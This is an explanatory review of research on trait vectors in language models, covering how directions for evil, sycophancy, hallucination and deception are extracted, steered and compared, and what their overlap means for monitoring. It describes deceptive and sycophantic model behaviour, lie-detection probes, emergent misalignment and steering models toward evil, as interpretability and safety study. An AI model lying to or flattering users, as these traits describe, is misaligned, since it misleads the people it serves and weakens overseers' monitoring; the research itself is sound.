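# Correlations among steering vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception in language models

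## What a trait vector is and how two of them are compared

A trait vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates responses showing some trait, such as malice or flattery, from responses that do not. Researchers use these vectors to monitor a model for unwanted behaviour and to steer it toward or away from a trait. The best-known ones are for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Deception has its own literature, much of it about detecting lies. The overlap among the four vectors affects whether each trait needs its own detector and whether a change along one vector signals changes along the others. If the four were nearly one direction, a single detector might catch most of the unwanted behaviour, and training that worsened one trait would probably worsen the rest.

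### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

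h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that arrives at the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier contributions. Izawa and colleagues warn that the stream therefore mixes the trait of interest with other information, such as factual knowledge and notions of space and time. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, the vector has 3,584 entries.

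### How researchers extract a trait vector

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a forerunner of this method in *Representation Engineering*. They read properties such as honesty from whole patterns of activation rather than from single neurons. They gave a model prompts that differed in the property, took the differences between the resulting activations, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences varied most. They called this direction a "reading vector" and scored new activations by their dot product with it. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were typically enough.

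Later work mostly dropped the principal components and subtracted one average from another. The name "persona vector" comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, which is summarised here from later papers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes Chen and colleagues' vectors as directions built from natural-language descriptions of traits. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and showed that these predict and control the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning (further training on a specialised set of examples). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) credits the same work with showing that post-training can push a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

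*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. It starts with two contrasting prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. For a chat model these are system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, so their prompts described a character instead. One version of "Alex" sets out to cause harm and the other has a strong ethical compass. The model then continues a sentence that places Alex in a situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Twenty situations, each used with five phrasings of the character description, give 100 responses for each version of Alex.

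A second language model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence, and the researchers use these scores to filter the responses. For chat models, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) requires a trait score of at least 50 for a positive example and below 50 for a negative one, with a coherence score of at least 50 for both. Without this filter, the positive examples for "evil" would include many refusals and half-hearted answers, and their average would be a poor measure of the trait. The filter can also leave no positive examples to average. When Zeng, Emami and Choi tried the method on the open model gpt-oss-20b, it refused to produce any when the system prompt contained the word "evil".

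For each retained response the researchers record the residual stream at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. They average these records within each side and subtract:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the mean for responses with the trait and h̄⁻ the mean for responses without it. Other averages are possible. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes versions from all prompt tokens and from the last prompt token alone, but uses the response average in its experiments.

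To steer a model, researchers add the vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

in which ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5 the added piece is half as long as a typical activation. A negative c pushes away from the trait.

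Steering with any large enough vector might disturb a model's output, so the same researchers ran two controls at matched strength. The first used a random direction. The second used the real responses, but flipped each positive or negative label with probability one half before recomputing the difference of means. Neither control changed trait scores much, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. This is decent evidence that the method finds something specific to the trait.

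This method can find different directions for the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogue and short stories. Each vector made the model more evil in most of the test formats, yet the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Changing the judge made much less difference, as vectors for the same trait from two different judges had cosines of at least 0.93. A modest cosine between an evil vector and a sycophancy vector therefore has to be interpreted knowing that two evil vectors can differ just as much. Cosines from papers that use different prompt formats are also not strictly comparable.

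### The traits

In this literature, *evil* means actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people out of malice. The trait is deliberately cartoonish because the recipe needs a clear contrast.

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. Angell and colleagues reuse the judge instructions from the 2025 work, which describe it as excessive agreement, praise and validation. The response shifts towards the user's apparent view, which may make it less accurate. In one test question, the user calls nine-to-five working hours outdated and asks whether the model agrees.

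*Hallucination* means stating invented facts as if they were known. When asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no information and sometimes gave a Latin name and a habitat.

*Deception* means asserting what the model internally represents as false, whether on instruction or unprompted. The definition uses Zou and colleagues' distinction between truthfulness and honesty. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it represents as true. A model that repeats a mistake it learned from its training data is untruthful but not dishonest, so the mistake does not count as deception.

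These definitions overlap. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of what they call sycophantic lying, in which a model answers a science question one way when asked plainly, then switches to the answer preferred by a user who claims expertise in the field. Such a response is both sycophantic and deceptive. Evil also overlaps with deception. One of the prompts Moskvoretskii and colleagues used lists deception among the tools of evil, and one of their sample "evil" answers to the wallet problem recommends making up a story so that nobody learns of the theft. Responses like that go into the evil average, so some similarity between an evil vector and a deception vector could come from the extraction material alone.

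*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In the standard case, a model learns to write insecure code and then behaves badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Where is the Mind?* presents persona vectors as an explanation, in which training shifts the model along a general "evil" direction because this is easier than teaching it the narrow habit.

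### Measures of relatedness

The simplest comparison is *cosine similarity*. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is computed from the two vectors alone, so it measures how much their directions overlap without depending on any particular set of texts. Its square is the fraction of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. Both vectors should come from the same layer, but the recommended layer can differ by trait. Izawa and colleagues report that the 2025 work recommended layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for most traits but layer 16 for hallucination, and they found that trait vectors in that model change direction sharply at layer 20. Two vectors with a low cosine similarity may still have similar effects. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract during a model's pretraining had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with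 the final versions, but still steered the finished model.

Plain cosine treats all directions in the space as equally important, although a model's activations vary a great deal along some and hardly at all along others. The *covariance-weighted cosine*, also called Mahalanobis cosine, corrects for this. Ying and colleagues define it as

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on some set of texts. Suppose there are just two dimensions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their plain cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because the dimension on which they disagree barely varies. Algebraically the quantity is the ordinary correlation between the scores that a and b assign to the same texts. It can therefore reveal that two vectors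 become active together even when the angle between them is wide, and it predicts probe transfer much better than plain cosine does. The price is that its value belongs to a pair of vectors and a dataset, and can change with the dataset.

*Projection* measures how far an activation extends along a trait vector. For an activation x it is x·v/‖v‖, which is positive when x points towards the trait and negative when it points away. To study fine-tuning, researchers replace x with the activations after training minus those before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) projects this difference onto the evil vector to measure how strongly a set of training examples pushes a model towards evil. Projecting the difference shows how a particular training run changed the model's activations, which comparing two fixed vectors cannot show. However, raw projections on different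 traits do not share a scale. *Neural Transparency* (2025) had to rescale them separately for each trait to produce trait scores for chatbots, and found that prompt length also affected them.

*Probe transfer* tests whether a probe trained to detect one behaviour also detects another. A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and a score well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Good transfer shows that what the probe learned from one behaviour is enough to detect the other, which neither kind of cosine measures directly. Transfer can be asymmetric. For example, a probe for lies may detect sycophancy better than a probe for sycophancy detects lies. Failed transfer is harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues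 argue that two behaviours may share a direction even when transfer fails, because training on one behaviour may not find it.

All of these are correlational. Zou and colleagues make the point about their own reading vectors: a direction that predicts a behaviour may play no part in producing it, and only manipulating the activations can establish a cause. For pairs of traits the corresponding test is the *cross-trait effect*, the change in one trait when researchers steer or train on another. If s(B) is the judge's score for trait B, the effect of steering along trait A is

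effect of A on B = s(B) with steering along A − s(B) without steering

A positive effect shows that pushing along A produces B, whatever the angle between the vectors, but not how. The vector for A may contain part of the vector for B, or A-like text may lead the model to write B-like text a few sentences later. Another design, which Zeng, Emami and Choi apply to 171 pairs, adds two trait vectors at once and scores both traits. This tests whether the traits can coexist in one response. Two traits may interfere with each other even if neither vector affects the other trait when used alone.

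### When a cosine is large

Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine as large as 0.2 (an angle of about 78 degrees), although that value would be unremarkable in two or three dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why in terms of squared length. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along one of them, the cosine is the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of that vector's d entries, one per dimension, add up to 1, so each square is about 1/d and the typical size of an entry is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the whole distribution of the cosine, which is symmetric around zero with variance 1/d and puts more than 99.7 per cent of random pairs within three standard deviations.

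In the 3,584-dimensional activation space of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about twelve standard deviations from zero, but projecting one vector onto the other captures only 4 per cent of its squared length (0.2² = 0.04). Two trait vectors with this cosine can be both "significantly aligned" and "almost orthogonal".

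The standard deviation of 0.017 is also too lenient a standard, because it assumes that all 3,584 dimensions are used equally. Ying and colleagues found that activations in a model with 8,192 dimensions effectively occupied fewer than 100. Random directions in a 100-dimensional space would have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 would be only two standard deviations from zero. Vectors built from shuffled labels, like those Moskvoretskii and colleagues used as a steering control, would be a fairer baseline than random vectors because they come from the same activations as the trait vectors.

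### A worked example

Suppose that several trait vectors, each of length 1, have half their squared length along a common direction c, and that the remainders r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are at right angles to c and to one another. With c and the remainders also scaled to length 1,

vᵢ = (c + rᵢ) / √2

The dot product of any two of these vectors is ½, so every pair has a cosine of 0.5. This similarity comes entirely from their common component.

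If a fine-tune moves the model 2 units along c and in no other direction, the projection on every trait vector rises by 2/√2, or about 1.41. A plot of the projections for evil, sycophancy and hallucination would show all three rising equally, although nothing specific to any of them had changed. A different fine-tune might move the model 2 units along each of r₁, r₂ and r₃ but not along c, and the three projections would rise by the same amount as before. Because the projections alone don't distinguish the two cases, one has to measure movement along c and along the remainders, or compare the total distance moved, which is 2 units in the first case and about 3.5 in the second.

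Real fine-tuned models show such joint rises. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), one model rose 2.4 standard deviations along the impolite vector, 2.1 along apathetic, 1.6 along humorous and 1.5 along evil. Those figures could come from four separate changes of character or from one broad change of tone. The paper cautions that its pooled associations do not independently validate every trait interpretation.

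One remedy is to subtract the average of all the vectors before comparing them, as Lu and colleagues did with several hundred vectors for character roles. This works well with hundreds of vectors, but with only a few, the subtraction itself distorts the cosines. In the example, subtracting the mean of n vectors turns every cosine of 0.5 into −1/(n − 1). For three traits that is −0.5, which looks like strong opposition even though the traits' specific parts are unrelated.

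The part that trait vectors have in common may be useful rather than an impurity. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracted vectors for five broad personality traits and found that some were correlated. Forcing all five to be orthogonal made steering substantially weaker. The researchers instead separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5, reasoning that coherent text requires some of the shared structure.

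## Measured angles between evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors

Researchers who re-ran the persona-vector method do not appear to have reported the cosine similarity between any two of the evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors. Their papers contain some indirect evidence about evil and sycophancy, but very little about the other two pairs.

Izawa and colleagues extracted vectors for all three traits from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the cosines they report compare vectors for the same trait at different depths of the model, not vectors for different traits. They also found that, of the many attention heads that work in parallel within a layer, the same three contribute most to every trait vector they tested. The traits may therefore share some mechanisms, but this doesn't determine the angles between their vectors, because each head can write in many different directions.

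### Published cosines

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) studied how to steer several traits at once. They built vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and deception, using five positive and five negative prompts per trait, as in the 2025 method. However, they illustrate the problem with cosines between conversational tones. The cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic tones, which they call redundancy, and −0.45 between concise and expert tones, which they call antagonism.

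A cosine of 0.46 is an angle of about 63 degrees, so vectors that count as redundant in this work can be far from parallel. By that standard, a cosine of 0.5 between the evil and sycophancy vectors would be high.

Studies of ordinary traits give a rough scale for comparison. *PERSONA* (2026) finds some unexpected overlaps, such as between outgoing and careless, and attributes them to stereotypes in the training text. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) presents a far larger matrix, covering 385 ordinary traits. The figures below come from different models and layers, so small differences between rows mean little.

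| Pair | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | *PERSONA* |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | *PERSONA* |
| Casual and empathetic tone | 0.46 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Agreeableness and openness | 0.37 | *Activation-Space Personality Steering* |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.04 | *Activation-Space Personality Steering* |
| Concise and expert tone | −0.45 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
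| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.55 | *Activation-Space Personality Steering* |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | *PERSONA* |

The closest thing to a measured cosine between evil and sycophancy is in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026). In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. In every model, the cosines were positive within the desirable traits and within the undesirable ones. Cosines between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. The reverse of harmlessness is fairly close to evil. If sycophancy belongs to the undesirable group, its cosine with the reversed harmlessness vector would be between 0.20 and 0.45, which means the two would share 4 to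 20 per cent of their squared length.

This estimate may reflect the instructions more than the model's behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any text, and used system prompts to describe the character it should adopt. One of the prompts against harmlessness describes the model as having no safety constraints. The resulting directions may partly separate instructions to behave well from permissive ones, regardless of which trait the prompt names.

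*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of HEXACO, a standard model of human personality, in four Llama and Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters. In these preliminary results, sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no correlation with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also had a notable correlation with honesty-humility, which the paper tentatively attributes to modesty.

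### How the vectors develop during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved at intervals during training. They did not study hallucination. They used 17 checkpoints from between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training, most of them early. At each checkpoint, they extracted new vectors and tested them by steering that same checkpoint.

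Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Before that, the model either could not write coherently or could not express the trait, so the underlying directions may have formed earlier. Evil reached its full steering strength almost at once, while humour had barely emerged by the end. If one direction controlled all four traits, they should have become steerable at about the same time. However, the staggered timing is only weak evidence for separate directions, because extraction needs examples that the model writes itself, and jokes are harder to write than threats.

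The researchers plotted the vectors from all the checkpoints in two dimensions to see how the directions changed. Each trait's vectors formed a continuous path, and the four traits were distinguishable from the start. The evil and impoliteness vectors moved in parallel, which the researchers took as a sign that the two traits' representations may be intertwined. The sycophancy vector followed a separate path and stayed close to its starting point.

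The pairing of evil with impoliteness did not persist in later training. OLMo-3's developers first fine-tuned the model on example conversations, then trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Steering towards impoliteness weakened in the first stage, probably because the example conversations are polite. Steering towards evil and sycophancy weakened only in the second stage, so by this measure evil is more like sycophancy than impoliteness.

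The study repeated the analysis on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training mix. The traits separated more cleanly on the map and drifted less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the first available Apertus checkpoint comes 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, by which time the vectors had probably settled.

The choice of layer could also have contributed. On OLMo-3, the researchers steered evil, sycophancy and impoliteness at layer 16. On Apertus, they steered evil and sycophancy at layer 16 but impoliteness at layer 20. If the maps use the same layers as the steering, some of the distance between evil and impoliteness on Apertus comes from comparing vectors from different layers.

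### Why a map is weaker evidence than a cosine

The map comes from multidimensional scaling, which places the vectors on a flat page so that the distances between them match those in the full space as closely as possible. Usually no arrangement preserves every distance. For example, four vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another are all √2 apart, but no four points on a page are all equally far apart. A map of these vectors would therefore show some pairs closer together than others, although every cosine is 0.

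Distance also depends on length:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos(a, b)

If two vectors at right angles both grow from length 1 to length 3, the distance between them rises from 1.4 to 4.2 while their cosine stays at 0. Typical activation lengths in OLMo-3 varied widely between checkpoints, especially early ones. Unless the researchers rescaled the vectors first, some of the movement on the map could come from the vectors getting longer.

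Two vectors can move exactly in parallel and still be separated by a wide angle. For example, adding (0, 0, 0.5) to both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) moves them identically but raises their cosine only from 0 to 0.2. The parallel paths of evil and impoliteness therefore suggest that training changed both vectors in a similar way, but they don't show how similar the vectors are to each other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed cosines between traits when comparing vectors from two judge models, but their text gives figures only for matching traits and adds that the vectors keep "trait-specific structure".

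### What the vectors consist of

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used the 2025 method to extract evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, then looked for simpler components inside them. A crosscoder is a network that learns to describe the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction in the activation space and tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, which automated tools label. Their crosscoder used 131,072 features to describe Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

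The highest cosine between any feature and a trait vector was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The best match among the same number of random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.07, so these matches are not due to chance. But even the closest feature accounts for only 14 per cent of the sycophancy vector's squared length. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that each trait is a composite of many features.

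Two identical trait vectors could both have a cosine of 0.38 with the same best feature, so low cosines with single features do not show that the trait vectors are far apart. Comparing which features different traits share is more informative, and the top-ten lists are suggestive.

| Trait | Closest feature | Features in the top ten that involve fiction or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | Torture, sexual violence and sadism (0.35) | Dramatic prose with introspective monologues (0.27); dialogue boundaries in role-play (0.26) |
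| Hallucination | Formal, professional or technical style (0.26) | Satirical news with fictional scenarios (0.24); creative writing on request (0.20); dramatic prose with introspective monologues (0.20) |
| Sycophancy | First-person emotional language with narcissistic personalities (0.38) | AI responses that accept role-playing requests (0.22) |

Only the dramatic-prose feature appears in more than one list. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it may be a general "roleplaying" feature. The evil vector has a component of 0.267 along this feature and the hallucination vector has one of 0.201, so the feature adds only about 0.05 (0.267 × 0.201) to the cosine between them.

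The component these vectors share also seems to reflect role-playing rather than morality. The features for violence, manipulation and fraud that rank high for evil are missing from the hallucination list, which mostly contains features for formal prose, corporate language and numbered lists. This makes sense because an invented fact is most convincing when it reads like a reference work. The extraction method could explain the role-playing, since its positive prompts ask the model to act out a trait. A vector that separates those responses from ordinary ones will include some of the acting as well as the trait. The sycophancy list also includes a feature for accepting role-play, which fits this explanation.

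The top ten features could miss a moral overlap if it is spread across hundreds of weaker ones. A direct test would be to extract vectors for harmless dramatic roles, such as a pirate or a ghost, remove what those role vectors have in common from the evil and hallucination vectors, and measure the angle again. If most of the overlap disappeared, that would mean it came mainly from playing a dramatic role.

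### Overlap that comes from the definitions

The standard description of evil lists deception as a tool, so evil and deception vectors overlap to some degree by construction. The amount of overlap depends on the kind of evil in the model's responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil responses into four types and found that the most common was instrumental evil, in which harm is a means to some other end. Deceit has an obvious use in this type of evil. Sadism became more common during pretraining, so the same definition produced a somewhat different trait at different checkpoints.

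The opposite of each trait matters as well. A trait vector is a difference between two averages, so the dot product of two trait vectors has four parts:

(a⁺ − a⁻)·(b⁺ − b⁻) = a⁺·b⁺ + a⁻·b⁻ − a⁺·b⁻ − a⁻·b⁺

The second part is large when the two traits have similar opposites. In the OLMo-3 study, the opposite of evil Alex is a natural helper who supports the people around him, and the opposite of impolite Alex is warm, patient and attentive. Subtracting two such similar characters makes the evil and impolite vectors more similar. If two traits share exactly the same opposite, and the three averages are orthogonal and equally long, the trait vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Similar opposites may account for some of the parallel movement on the map.

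The definitions of evil and sycophancy have opposing effects on the cosine between their vectors. Sycophantic Alex is warm and desperate to please, which resembles the opposite of evil and lowers the cosine through the last part of the formula. But he is also insincere, and his opposite prides himself on intellectual honesty, so any deceit in the evil responses raises the cosine. These effects could cancel out, so the cosine might be near zero even if both vectors contain a dishonest component and opposite amounts of warmth.

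### Agreement between vectors for the same trait

The extraction method limits how similar two trait vectors can appear. Even evil vectors have cosines below 0.5 with one another when they come from different prompt formats (0.43 to 0.48 when the judges also differed). Yet when Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered dialogue with these vectors, the one from stories raised evil scores by 25.5 points, while the one from dialogue raised them by 18.8.

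The choice of statistical method matters too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares five directions for deception and five for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, two directions are differences of means, using either the last relevant token or the average over all relevant tokens. The other three come from logistic regression, which fits a boundary between two classes, using the last token, the average or a learned weighting of tokens. The paper plots the cosines among the five and explains that values well below 1 indicate different directions, but its text does not state the values.

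Its other tests show that such differences can matter. On one set of deceptive scenarios, the averaged difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions both detected deception very well, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97. Bajwa and Poesio then steered the model with each direction and measured how readily it judged an honest transcript to be deceptive. On a scale where 1 is the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, the difference-of-means direction raised the judgement by 0.05 and the logistic-regression direction lowered it by 0.09. Both effects are small, but two directions with the same label and nearly the same accuracy should shift the judgement the same way.

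A difference-of-means direction for sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.88 on arithmetic questions when computed from the last token, and 0.80 when averaged over the reply. The sycophantic and candid replies in this dataset differ mainly in their final words, so averaging over the whole reply weakens that difference by including text they share. The standard persona-vector method also averages over the whole response, so it may lose some of the signal in short answers.

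The paper doesn't report a cosine between the deception and sycophancy directions. It uses layer 12 to detect deception and layer 19 to detect sycophancy, so its ten directions are not all in the same space.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical character roles achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the effect of a vector made to control sycophancy, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper notes that a cosine this small does not establish a separate mechanism. The same is true of a small cosine between evil and sycophancy vectors.

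Simple geometry sets one limit on apparent similarity. If two evil vectors have a cosine of r, no sycophancy vector can have a cosine above √((1 + r)/2) with both of them. For r = 0.45 the limit is 0.85. A stricter limit follows if each measured vector is the true direction plus an unrelated error:

measured cosine = true cosine × √(r_A · r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the typical cosines between two vectors for the same trait. If both are 0.45, even identical traits would have a measured cosine of only 0.45, and a measured 0.2 would correspond to a true value of about 0.44. Psychologists use the same correction for unreliable questionnaires.

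The correction fails when the errors are related, as they probably are when researchers use one prompt format for every trait. *Who's asking?* (2024) derived vectors from yes-or-no questions. Vectors had higher cosines when "Yes" was the answer that matched the trait, whatever the trait was. The differences between traits became clear only when the researchers limited the comparison to vectors for which "Yes" was the matching answer. Unrelated traits can therefore look alike because they share a format, and one trait can look like several if its format varies. To separate these effects for evil and sycophancy, researchers would need to extract vectors for both traits in several formats and compare the cosines between traits with those between formats of the same trait.

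## What hundreds of trait vectors have in common

Evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception are all undesirable. If a language model represents "good" and "bad" along one strong direction, the four vectors should overlap even if they differ in other ways. Four vectors are too few to test this, since a few similar prompts could produce the same overlap. Several studies have instead extracted hundreds of trait vectors from one model and looked for the directions that most of them share.

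### Finding the main directions

The usual tool is principal component analysis, which summarises many vectors with a few directions:

1. Write the trait vectors as the rows of a table and subtract the average row from each.
2. Find the unit vector u that makes the sum of squared projections, (v₁·u)² + (v₂·u)² + …, as large as possible. This is the first principal component.
3. Divide that sum by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. The result is the component's share of the variance.
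4. Remove each vector's part along u and repeat. The next component is always at right angles to the earlier ones.

Squaring makes a trait count equally whether it points along u or against it. Each component therefore has two ends, and researchers name it by looking at which traits lie at each end.

The share of variance that each component explains depends on the list of traits. If 60 vectors about intelligence lay along one direction and 40 about kindness along another, the first component would explain about 60 per cent of the variance because the list had more words for intelligence. Subtracting the average vector also removes anything that all the vectors share equally, so researchers have to check the average separately.

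### Competence and warmth

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* applies this analysis to 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B. The traits come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. To elicit one end of a scale, the researchers told the model to be a character the volunteers had rated at that end, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". The character names mattered most for harmful traits. When the prompt used only the trait word, the model gave too few usable responses for the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales, but it gave enough for all 54 when the prompt also named a character.

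The first component accounts for 37 per cent of the variance and concerns competence and refinement. The scales most closely aligned with it include factual–exaggerating, knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague. The second accounts for 22 per cent and concerns warmth and hostility, with scales such as warm–cold, cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful. Each later component accounts for less than 10 per cent. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in 1968 when they analysed human judgements of trait words, and described them as social good–bad and intellectual good–bad axes.

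This model separates good from bad along two perpendicular directions, and the scales closest to evil belong to the smaller one. A different list of traits might change which direction is larger.

The paper also checked for a component shared by all the vectors. The mean of all the vectors was only 6.8 per cent as long as a typical trait vector, and the mean cosine over all 73,920 pairs was 0.003. These figures are weaker evidence against a shared component than they seem, because the direction of each scale is arbitrary. Reversing cruel–kind to kind–cruel flips the sign of that vector's cosine with every other vector, so positive and negative values tend to cancel.

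Squared cosines do not cancel, and another of the paper's figures gives their average. The participation ratio, a measure of how many components matter, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) = 5.16

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the components. If the vectors have similar lengths, the mean squared cosine is the reciprocal, 1/5.16 or 0.19. A typical cosine between two of these traits is therefore about 0.44 in size, compared with 0.017 for random vectors. By this standard, the range of 0.20 to 0.45 inferred earlier for sycophancy and reversed harmlessness is unremarkable, although it comes from other models and another method.

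The 385 scales do not include the usual vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Evil presumably lies towards the cold end of the warmth component. Hallucination is harder to place because an invented fact is the opposite of "factual" but often comes in confident, formal prose. When the researchers tested their vectors on quotations from 256 other characters, the profiles usually agreed with human ratings (median correlation 0.33). They failed for characters whose speech differs from their nature. Denny Crane, a declining and absent-minded lawyer in a television series, scored as focused and precise because he talks confidently. A model that invents facts fluently might look competent for the same reason, and a sycophantic one might look warm.

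### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues analysed 240 traits in three larger models, using contrasting prompts for each trait, as in the 2025 persona-vector method. Four components explained 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did so in Llama. The table lists the five traits closest to each end of the first component.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | Edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
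| Qwen 3 32B | Calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | Mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | Flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

In Gemma and Qwen, the first component looks more like a contrast between careful and unruly than between good and bad. Only Llama's first component also has a clear social contrast, between agreeable and antagonistic. In Qwen, "callous" is among the traits at one extreme of the third component, with "benevolent" and "forgiving" at the other. The first component also resembles the competence axis in the 385-trait study, which used a different model and prompting method. Both have diligence and precision at one end.

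Lu and colleagues think that the component measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, the helpful persona that developers train a chat model to adopt. To test this they asked the models to play 275 roles. The first component of the role vectors ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants to bards, ghosts and hermits, and the models' default activations lay almost at the professional extreme. They then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

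Assistant Axis = mean activation as the Assistant − mean of the role vectors

In Qwen, traits on the Assistant's side of this axis include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and traits on the other side include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic".

Much of what is unlike the Assistant is harmless. Gemma's default activations were least similar to the vectors for poetic, petty, zealous, romantic and disorganised, and only some of these are faults. To measure the link with harm, Lu and colleagues had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant,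 yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Answers close to the Assistant were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

Distance from the Assistant therefore makes harm possible without determining whether it happens. An intervention supports the first half of that claim. Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection on the axis and corrected any activation that fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

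Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. The correction raises any activation below the minimum τ along this axis to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a villainous persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The same correction would presumably make it harder for a model to play an angel, so its success doesn't show that the axis represents morality.

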